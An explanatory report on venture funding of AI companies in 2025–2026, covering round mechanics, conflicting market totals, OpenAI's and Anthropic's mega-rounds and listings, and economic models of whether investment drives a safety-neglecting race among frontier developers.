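# Venture investment in AI companies: its effect on the pace of AI and on regulation

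## How AI companies raise money and how much they have raised

Venture capital is money that investors put into private, fast-growing companies in exchange for shares. They hope for a large gain when another company buys the business or its shares begin trading on a stock exchange. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence received more than half of the world's venture capital in 2025. In 2026 a large part of the money went to a few frontier companies, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, raised the most.

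People who follow AI policy draw different conclusions from this investment. Some think the money fuels a race in which companies neglect safety. Others think commercial success pays for safety work, that capital should flow freely under light rules, or that the boom is a bubble. Much of the disagreement is factual: whether money speeds up AI, reduces testing, or changes what legislators do, and whether wide use makes AI harder to restrict. The answers depend on how the funding works and how large it is, and published totals differ by more than one might expect.

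### Funds, rounds and exits

A venture fund is a pool of money with a limited life, usually about ten years. Most of the money comes from backers such as pension funds, university endowments and rich families. The fund's managers buy shares in young companies and eventually return the proceeds to the backers, keeping a fee and part of the profit.

AI companies raise money in rounds. In each round, a company sells new shares at a price agreed with investors, and that price multiplied by the total number of shares is the company's valuation. Seed rounds come first and typically pay for a prototype, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), a quarterly survey based on data from the research company PitchBook, generally treats Series A and B as early-stage, Series C and D as late-stage, and Series E onward as "growth". In the first half of 2026, the median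 round was $2.7 million at seed, $14.5 million at Series A and $121.7 million at Series D or later, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026).

Suppose a company and a fund agree that the existing business is worth $60 million, and the fund pays the company $15 million for new shares. These numbers are invented but close to the Series A medians. The company is then valued at $75 million, and the fund owns 15/75, or 20%. For a tenfold return, that stake has to reach $150 million. If the company never sold another share, it would need to be worth $750 million, but it will almost certainly sell more. If two later rounds each give new investors 20% of the company, the fund's share shrinks to 20% × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8%, and the company has to be worth $150 million ÷ 0.128, or about $1.17 billion. To reach that in eight years, its value would have to grow 41% a year.

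Investors get cash at an exit, and until then their gain exists only on paper. An exit is either a sale of the company or a listing on a stock exchange (an initial public offering, or IPO). Many companies reach neither, and their shares end up worthless.

Fund managers expect this, and their calculations depend on it. Suppose a fund puts $15 million into each of ten companies. Seven fail, two return what they cost, and one is the tenfold success from the example. The fund has turned $150 million into $180 million, a return of less than 2% a year over ten years, before fees. To treble its money over the decade (a little under 12% a year), the fund would need its one success to return 28 times the stake rather than ten.

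A venture fund can lose only what it invests in a company, but its potential gain is unlimited. A fund manager therefore does better with ten companies that might become enormous than with ten that will probably do fairly well. The growth also has to come soon, because the fund has to close. Even a good business, such as a profitable firm growing at 10% a year, is therefore a poor venture investment.

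Anthropic is an example of a successful venture investment. At the price of its stock market listing in November 2026, the stake of one early investor, ICONIQ Capital, was worth around $30 billion, according to a Reuters estimate cited in Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. That is about a fifth of the $145.9 billion that venture funds worldwide raised from their backers in 2025, by KPMG's (2026) count.

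### The totals from 2012 to 2026

The OECD brief *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which uses data from the firm Preqin, puts venture investment in AI firms at $8.3 billion in 2012. Investment rose to $257.3 billion in 2021, at the top of a general boom that the brief links to pandemic demand for services such as remote work and telemedicine. It fell by more than half to $123.6 billion in 2023, then recovered to $258.7 billion in 2025. AI firms received 61% of all venture capital that year, up from 30% in 2022.

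By 2025, annual AI venture funding had recovered to almost exactly its 2021 peak in dollars, though it was still lower after inflation. AI firms' share of all venture investment nearly doubled over that period, to 61%, because investment outside AI fell from roughly $550 billion to $168 billion.

Between 2012 and 2022, the largest category of AI investment was transport, especially self-driving cars, which received $147.4 billion. In 2025, the largest was what Preqin calls IT infrastructure and hosting, which received $109.3 billion and includes model developers such as Anthropic, the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

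Venture investment across all industries reached a record $332.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to KPMG's revised figures. The previous record was $206.2 billion, in the last quarter of 2021. KPMG has since added the third quarter to its series. Crunchbase and CB Insights also publish counts of the whole market. Crunchbase's numbers appear in Riley (2026), in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*, and in the National Law Review. The Russian newspaper Kommersant published CB Insights' numbers in *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

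| World venture funding, 2026 | KPMG (PitchBook data) | Crunchbase | CB Insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $332.9bn | $305bn | about $291bn |
| April–June | $227.4bn | $205bn | about $220bn |
| July–September | $170.9bn | $159bn | $187.2bn |
| Nine months | about $731bn | $679bn | $698.3bn |

(The first two CB Insights quarters follow from its nine-month total and the percentage fall it gives for the third. Crunchbase's total is larger than the sum of its quarters, presumably because late reports raised the earlier ones.)

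All three counts show investment rising sharply early in the year and then falling. Most of the fall comes from two deals, a $122 billion round by OpenAI in the first quarter and a $65 billion round by Anthropic in the second. Without them, KPMG's quarterly totals are $211 billion, $162 billion and $171 billion, all still well above the 2025 quarterly average of about $127 billion. Even with the slowdown, KPMG's total for the first nine months of 2026 came within about $20 billion of its full-year record of $750.9 billion, set in 2021.

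AI's share of funding also rose and fell with the giant rounds. CB Insights attributes $495.5 billion of the nine-month total, or 71%, to AI companies. The share was about 77% in the first half of the year and 55% in the third quarter.

### A few companies, most of them American

Four companies raised $188 billion in the record first quarter of 2026: OpenAI ($122 billion), Anthropic ($30 billion), xAI ($20 billion) and Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent ($16 billion). AllMind AI's *Q1 2026 Shatters Venture Funding Records*, citing Crunchbase, puts their share of world venture funding at 65%, but $188 billion is nearer 63% of Crunchbase's rounded total of $300 billion and about 57% of KPMG's larger total. Riley reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone accounted for 43% of world venture funding in the first half of the year.

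Investment then became somewhat less concentrated. In the third quarter, 27 companies that each raised $1 billion or more accounted for a third of the world total. More money was going to fewer companies, however. CB Insights counted about 23,500 deals in the first nine months of 2026, 18% fewer than a year earlier, and deals for AI companies fell 21%.

The typical AI company receives little of the money invested in AI. According to the OECD, the mean AI venture deal in 2025 was $35.8 million and the median was $5 million. Rounds of more than $100 million made up 73% of the total value, and the five largest made up about a quarter of it. Three-quarters of the deals were early-stage. The gap between mean and median was wider in Kommersant's 2026 figures, which cover startups of every kind and put the mean at $49.8 million and the median at $3.4 million. The same statistics include both seed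 rounds and OpenAI's $122 billion raise.

Investors also value late-stage AI companies more highly than others. According to a PitchBook report that Business Today summarises, the median US AI company at Series D or later had a valuation of $4.7 billion in early 2026, before counting the new money, compared with about $1.3 billion for companies outside AI.

Firms in the United States received 75% of AI venture money in 2025, or $194 billion. The European Union received 6%, and China and the United Kingdom 5% each. Investors based in the US supplied only 56% of the money whose origin Preqin could identify, so a good deal of foreign capital goes to American companies. Decisions by the US federal and state governments therefore affect most of the firms that receive the money.

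Outside the US, a single round can greatly change a national total. Three deals made up about half of British AI venture funding in 2025. European tech funding nearly doubled from October to November 2026, reaching €11.9 billion. Tech.eu's *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November* (2026) attributes about 38% of November's total to one $5 billion round by Isomorphic Labs, a British company that uses AI to design drugs. Venture funding in China reached $35.1 billion across all industries in the spring of 2026, its highest quarterly total in more than four years, of which $7.4 billion went to the model developer DeepSeek.

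Venture figures also leave out much of the spending on AI. Google and Meta fund their AI work largely from their own profits, and governments fund some AI work directly. The OECD brief cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment by firms and public bodies in the EU alone may have reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times global AI venture capital that year. A low venture total is therefore weak evidence that a country or company is doing little AI development.

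### Why the counts disagree

For 2025, the OECD puts all venture capital investment at $427.1 billion and Crunchbase puts it at $440 billion, while KPMG's revised quarterly figures add up to about $508 billion. Estimates of AI's share differ much more. The OECD puts it at 61%, while the consulting firm Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts it at "more than a quarter".

Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions of an AI firm. The OECD combines Preqin's industry labels with an automated keyword search of each firm's business description. This will catch any company that describes its product as AI-powered, and few startups now have a reason not to. Bain appears to use a much narrower definition, since its commentary lists robotics, semiconductors and autonomous vehicles as separate sectors from AI. If so, Bain might not count Waymo's $16 billion as AI investment.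 Both sources show AI's share rising fast. Bain's figure rose from 7% in 2023 to 15% in 2024 and then past 25%.

*India AI Funding Nearly Doubles To Record $1.6 Billion In Jan-Sep 2026* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the data firm Tracxn put worldwide AI funding at $383.5 billion for January to September 2026. That is $112 billion less than CB Insights found for the same months. *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* (James, 2026) covers only generative AI application companies and reports that they raised about $70 billion in the second quarter, including Anthropic's $65 billion, across 18 deals. The OECD's subtotal for generative AI in 2025, $35.3 billion, is smaller than the $40 billion round that OpenAI announced in March of that year, so it cannot include all the money that went to companies like OpenAI.

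The totals also depend on what counts as venture capital. PitchBook's definition covers equity investment in startups from almost any outside source, including individuals, large corporations and institutions, and it includes deals that are partly debt. CB Insights seems to use a definition at least as broad. Its list of the largest European deals in the third quarter of 2026 ranks Mistral first, with $3.5 billion, and Liverpool Football Club third, with $2.2 billion.

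A funding round can be counted before investors have paid all the money. OpenAI (2026) announced its $122 billion as "committed capital", which is a promise to pay. Amazon's part was $50 billion, and $35 billion of that depended on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The data companies still counted the full $122 billion in the first quarter, so more than a tenth of that record quarter's total was money that might arrive later or never.

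The date assigned to a funding round can also change. Between its first-quarter and second-quarter editions of 2026, KPMG raised its figure for the first quarter of 2025 from $95.7 billion to $129.4 billion and cut its figure for the second quarter of 2025 from $165 billion to $127.5 billion. PitchBook most likely moved OpenAI's $40 billion round from the second quarter to the first. A similar difference in dating may explain why CB Insights lists a $10 billion OpenAI deal in the third quarter of 2026, while the largest rounds in the National Law Review's summary of Crunchbase data for that quarter are two of $5 billion each.

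Every firm that tracks venture investment in AI finds a steep rise and extreme concentration, so the direction is not in doubt. But comparing one tracking firm's figure for AI's share of investment with another's is close to meaningless, and small quarterly changes deserve little weight. For questions about frontier companies, individual funding rounds are better evidence than market totals, because the companies announce them and the tracking firms mostly agree on their size.

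### A $122 billion round is hardly venture capital

The list below shows OpenAI's recent funding rounds. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) includes the earlier two.

| Announced | Raised | Valuation after the round | Share of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6bn | $157bn | 4% |
| March 2025 | $40bn | $300bn | 13% |
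| March 2026 | $122bn | $852bn | 14% |

The last of these has the legal form of a venture round, since a private company sold new shares to outside investors at an agreed price. In most other respects it has little in common with the model of a fund making ten investments and hoping that one succeeds.

Venture funds could not have paid for this $122 billion round. All the world's venture funds together raised $98.8 billion from their backers in the first half of 2026, according to KPMG. Three large companies provided $110 billion, or 90%, of the money for the round: $50 billion from Amazon, and $30 billion each from the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. Venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and Thrive shared the remaining $12 billion with asset managers like BlackRock and T. Rowe Price, Singapore's state investor Temasek, the University of California,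 and individuals who put in over $3 billion through their banks.

The expected returns are different too. For investors who bought at an $852 billion valuation to make ten times their money, OpenAI would need to be worth about $8.5 trillion, even if it never issued another share. Apple, the most valuable company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms, was worth about $5.1 trillion in November 2026, so these investors could not sensibly plan on a tenfold gain. They accepted a smaller multiple in return for what they saw as a better chance of getting it, as people usually do when they invest in large established companies. Amazon and Nvidia also had a motive that an ordinary fund lacks, because OpenAI spends the money on computing that they sell.

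OpenAI is the extreme case of a broader shift towards corporate investors. In the first quarter of 2026, rounds with at least one corporate investor made up $274.6 billion of the $332.9 billion total, or 82%, up from about half in 2023. This figure counts the full value of those rounds, so it overstates what the corporations themselves invested. Venture capitalists took the early risk in frontier AI, but by 2026 cloud providers, chip companies and very large institutions were providing most of the money in the biggest rounds. A company like OpenAI therefore has to meet their expectations more than those of a venture fund with a ten-year life.

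### The move to the stock market

Few early backers have got their money out in the past several years. Venture investors as a group have been paying in more than they get back, according to the PitchBook report in Business Today. In the third quarter of 2026, PitchBook and the US venture industry's trade association counted only 18 companies going public, while 992 private companies valued at a billion dollars or more were worth $5.7 trillion on paper. A few AI listings could change that balance almost by themselves. PitchBook thought SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI might together produce about $3 trillion in exits.

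SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, was the first of the larger AI companies to list its shares. It bought the AI developer xAI for $250 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which gave xAI's investors an exit through a sale, and in June it listed on the Nasdaq exchange at a valuation of more than $2 trillion. The offering initially raised $75 billion, and the banks running it then used their option to sell extra shares, bringing the total to $85.7 billion. Only part of that sum counts as AI funding, because investors were also buying into the rocket and satellite businesses. Smaller AI companies had already listed, including the Chinese model developers Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong early in the year and the American chipmaker Cerebras, which raised $5.5 billion in May.

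Anthropic followed on November 19, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising $81.3 billion in the base offering. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) calls this the largest listing on record, which is true of base offerings, but SpaceX's final total was higher once extra shares were included. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from the $380 billion at which private investors had valued it in the first quarter. By selling only about 5% of itself, Anthropic raised more than OpenAI had got from Amazon and Nvidia together. The shares closed the first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. They later dipped below the offer price but by early December stood 45% above it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report.

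OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June and had been aiming to list in the last quarter of 2026. It has since postponed the listing to the first half of 2027 and has not fixed a date, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In the meantime it is raising another private round. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it had expected, and it cut the target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Its annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own forecast for the quarter. By the first week of December it had collected $11 billion of the $20 billion, according to a report by the news site The Information,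 cited in the Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). That week OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to prepare for the "increasing scrutiny" of being a public company and said revenue would now be their most important business metric, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*.

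## The view that investment fuels a race in which safety loses

Many people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think the money described above makes those risks worse. A frontier company that builds the most powerful AI first stands to gain an enormous business, but if its haste causes a disaster, it shares the loss with everyone else. Each company therefore goes faster and takes less care than they would all choose if they could decide together.

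Some people who hold this view have worked at AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Financial Express, *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, 2026). Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the worry about racing.

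### Where investors come in

Neither Coxon nor Benton mainly blames investors. Coxon says Anthropic races because its staff believe nobody else will act responsibly, and a race driven by that belief could be funded from any source. Those who blame investment in particular need a further argument, and they can point to the prize, the number of competitors and the supply of compute.

The prize is the value of leading the market. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled in 2026, which gave every rival an idea of what success might be worth. A valuation is only investors' estimate of the prize, which would exist without it. But each funding round is also a smaller prize, because a company that seems to be falling behind raises less, as OpenAI found this autumn.

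Outside capital also affects how many companies can compete. Unlike Google and Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had no older business whose profits could pay for frontier models. Investment buys the compute used to build better AI, and better AI attracts more investment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe this loop in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, though their main subject is rivalry between the United States and China.

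The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, says the hope of profit steers what companies build. At Davos in 2025, he said they were investing heavily in AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, because "that's where they can make the fast buck", as Fortune (2026) reports. Bengio would rather see AI that only makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own. Others argue that investment spreads AI so widely that restricting it becomes politically difficult.

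### Early models of the race

In its simplest form, the argument is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set it out in order to reject it. Suppose two developers each get 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points each instead of 3.

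*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a fuller model that includes safety, and most later work cites it. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter *e*, called "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing.

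Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also raises the risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or stays at full safety if that number is above 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose *s* = 1/2, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose *s* = 1/5, which gives an 80% chance.

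In this model, more investment could raise or lower the danger. A market in which the winner takes nearly everything raises *e*, and with it the danger, and new entrants usually raise the danger too. Spending on compute lowers the danger if it makes some companies far more capable than others (a higher μ), because a company gains little by cutting corners when the gaps are wide, but raises it if it brings several companies to the same level.

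Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster when neither team knows either team's capability. The chance is 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and 42% when each knows both, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. In the model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so the teams cannot respond to each other as the race goes on.

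### Gan's model, step by step

The economist Li Gan has published one of the most detailed recent versions of this view. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each company divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Gan starts with shares of 45%, 50% and 5%, and total compute doubles every six months whatever the company does. Capability advances at a speed equal to research productivity times the square root of the compute in capability research, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. Productivity rises tenfold over the period, since better models help with research.

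These rules give a formula for how long the takeoff period lasts. If *T* is its length in months and *x* is the share of compute in capability research, then with Gan's numbers

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

At a share of 50%, the square root is 1 and *T* is 18 months. At 25%, the square root is 1.41, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83 = 3.59, and *T* is 22.1 months. A company that halves its research share therefore arrives only about four months later, because the share enters the formula through its square root and because a slower company has more compute when it reaches each later stage. Extra money has a limited effect for the same reasons. If investors paid for twice as much compute throughout, the period would shrink from 18 months to 14.4.

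Gan then adds the danger, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet:

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger per step forward × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge).

Safety knowledge builds up over time. In Gan's numbers, a year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been. A company that goes slower has more safety knowledge by the time it reaches each level, but it also spends more months exposed to the hazard at that level. The monthly hazards add up to a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

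The last part is a contest for commercial leadership. Each month of head start improves a company's odds against a rival by about 7.8%, so a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level. The winner takes half the industry's final value, and all three companies split the other half equally. A catastrophe at any of them leaves all three with nothing.

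A company will accept another month of delay only if the delay removes enough hazard. If one rule bound all three companies, the hurdle would be just the cost of waiting, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A racing company has a much higher one:

hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly cost of waiting, κ the strength of the contest and π the prize's share of the industry's value. The company counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, which raises the hurdle to 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%. The prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. The total is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the 0.25% hurdle under a common rule.

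### What Gan finds

| Case in Gan's model | Compute in capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
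| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule in the third row would bring the companies the most combined value. It almost stops capability research, and progress continues mainly because compute keeps growing. No single country is likely to wait that long. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), bases the allowed delay on an estimate that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country halted. With a year's delay the probability of catastrophe is still 47%, so the 6% figure describes an ideal rather than a likely result of regulation.

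On average, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but its share depends on which cause Gan removes first. If Gan removes the prize for speed first, the probability falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes each company count all the hazard its own research adds, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including the prize.

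The size of the prize has a large effect in Gan's model. When Gan halves the prize's share of the industry's value and keeps the strength of the contest the same, research falls to 8% of compute and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49%. When the share is raised to 75%, research reaches its maximum and the probability of catastrophe reaches 81%. If investment does enlarge the prize, this part of the model most directly supports the case against investment.

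Each company races harder when more companies join, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the danger. This result assumes that, at a given research share, a new company does not change the industry's total hazard. If each new company instead adds its own full hazard, companies may race less hard, but in Gan's calculations the total risk still rises.

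One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single company cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. Taken literally, though, an 18-point fall would still be a very good reason for one company to slow down.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every company publishes its capability findings immediately, they all slow to the same pace as under the common rule. No company can get ahead, because all of them build on the same work. Each company's research also moves everyone forward together, so each bears the full danger it adds. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and either habit brings back part of the race. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish. The model covers loss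 of control but leaves out the harm that people might do with the published methods.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan takes both the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that reached them by judgement. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, and then chooses the strength of the contest that makes them do so. The exercise therefore shows how strong competition would have to be if the assumptions about the companies' behaviour and the size of the danger are right, but it cannot measure how strong competition is.

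The contest explains less when the estimated danger is lower. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for an average of 44% of that difference. If the chance is below about 12%, Gan can explain the race without a prize, because what is lost by waiting and the neglected part of the hazard are enough. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, although these are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff.

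The argument also depends on extra time making AI safer. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, slowing down would only mean more months of exposure, and in the model even a common rule would not slow anyone. Gan acknowledges in the companion paper that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. I think this is the weakest part of the calculation, but it matters less for the broader view, since few people think more time for testing would be worthless.

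The model has some further gaps when applied to investors. Gan discounts the future at 3% a year, while a venture fund that wants to triple its money in a decade needs a return of about 12% a year. At a 12% discount rate, the payoff loses 1% of its value for each month of delay, and the hurdle without any prize rises from 0.75% to 3%. Even the best common rule would then leave a risk somewhat above 12%, because the companies would jointly choose to move faster. If managers become as impatient as their investors, that alone gives them a reason to race.

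Customers could have the opposite effect. Companies in the model earn nothing from them before the takeoff period ends, but real investors care a good deal about revenue, and serving customers uses chips that could otherwise go to research, so pressure to earn money now might slow capability research. Gan also fixes safety research at 5% of compute, so the model covers only speed and cannot show that racing reduces safety spending. Company records and experiments with human players could help show whether it does.

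### Models that reach other conclusions

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two companies watch each other and change speed at any time. A safe level of capability rises steadily, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading company goes beyond it. A disaster ends both companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on how large the danger is:

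- When the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace, and racing is an equilibrium.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or keep to the safe pace.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium, and pacing is.

Here *g* is the speed at which the safe level rises, as a fraction of a company's top speed. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In the simplest case, where the hazard is constant beyond the safe level, a hazard of 1.2 is above both cutoffs and rules out unrestrained racing. If progress becomes more profitable and α doubles to 4, the cutoffs rise to 1.5 and 2. The same hazard is then below both and no longer sustains a safe pace, so a more profitable market can restart a race.

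In the middle range, each company would keep to the safe pace if it expected the other to do so. The companies are therefore no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and trust and verification become valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point, mainly about states. Racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, they argue, but one can influence what the opponent does. Companies that have already gone far beyond the safe level, however, may keep racing even when the danger is high, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

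Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of knowing what rivals are doing. They find that hiding their newest models for a while lets companies gain more by cheating, which makes a safe pace harder to sustain. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams choose only once, so a team can use knowledge of its rivals only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies interact repeatedly and can use that knowledge to catch cheats. Frontier companies release models every few months and constantly react to each other, so the assumption of repeated interaction fits them better.

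*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that the size of the catastrophe does not deter racing at all. The risk affects every competitor's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when each decides when to deploy. This is plausible if a company expects the same danger whether it or a rival goes first, but much less plausible if the company's own restraint makes disaster less likely, as it does in the work of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh.

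*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) deals most directly with funding. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it towards speed and raises the risk. Giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner. If the number of companies is below a critical level, the extra resources also make the outcome safer, because companies spend some of them on safety. Above that level, they make the outcome more dangerous, and companies race even though they expect building the AI to do them more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a company would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

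This result implies that investment makes AI more dangerous when it brings in more racers, but may not when it goes to a few existing companies, as most recent investment has. Nobody knows whether the industry is above or below the critical number. The same researchers are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one company, and expect rivals to slow down if its commitment is credible. Gan finds that, for small changes, rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with the rest of a company's value and speed up when it is small.

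Competition makes companies neglect catastrophic risks, but not every kind of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many ordinary accidents, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. Start-ups under pressure to raise revenue quickly are especially prone to neglecting catastrophic risks. The claim that competition harms safety is easier to defend when limited to these risks, because customers who could leave a company over repeated product failures cannot punish it after a catastrophe that destroys the market.

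### What holders of the view ask for

Most people who hold this view want rules or agreements that bind every company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing capability development so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of other American AI companies soon voiced support. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Benton thinks that even holding progress at its present pace could be a win, but notes that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would risk antitrust liability.

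Benton also asks for more disclosure about capability gains, stricter reporting of incidents and near misses, and independent assessment against minimum standards. Fudenberg and Koh's results support more disclosure. Gan is less optimistic about audits alone. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but does not limit their speed. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the companies respond by racing harder. Under a common rule, the same safety share lowers it to 4%.

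*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, October 2026) urges researchers who put safety first to leave these companies, because safety teams are not slowing the race enough and government regulation will probably not arrive in time. Bengio accepts that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, profit incentives and the race, but rejects the argument that each company must win the race because only it will behave well. One alternative for these researchers is LawZero, a non-profit without shareholders that Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, roughly one six-hundredth of what OpenAI raised in a single round.

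The appeal also carries a risk. Bengio grants that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. If the most careful people leave and the companies keep their pace, fewer people will be checking the models they release. To make up for that loss, the departures would have to slow the companies down or lead to safety methods that the companies adopt.

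## The view that commercial success pays for safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Bengio. He argues that because many groups can build powerful AI, careful people should be among the leaders, and that they need investors and customers to stay there. He makes this case in two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

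Amodei starts from the claim that the danger of AI depends on how developers train, test and secure their models. A careful company makes its own models safer, and he thinks it can also make other companies' models safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top". The company publishes safety methods that rivals can use, attracts recruits who care about safety, and tells the public what it knows about the risks.

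A safety-focused company has to be at the frontier partly for research. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the dangers of that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. He also thinks rivals copy a leader more readily than a straggler. Governments probably listen more to leaders too. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, the six signatories of the White House accord were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. None of these is a small company.

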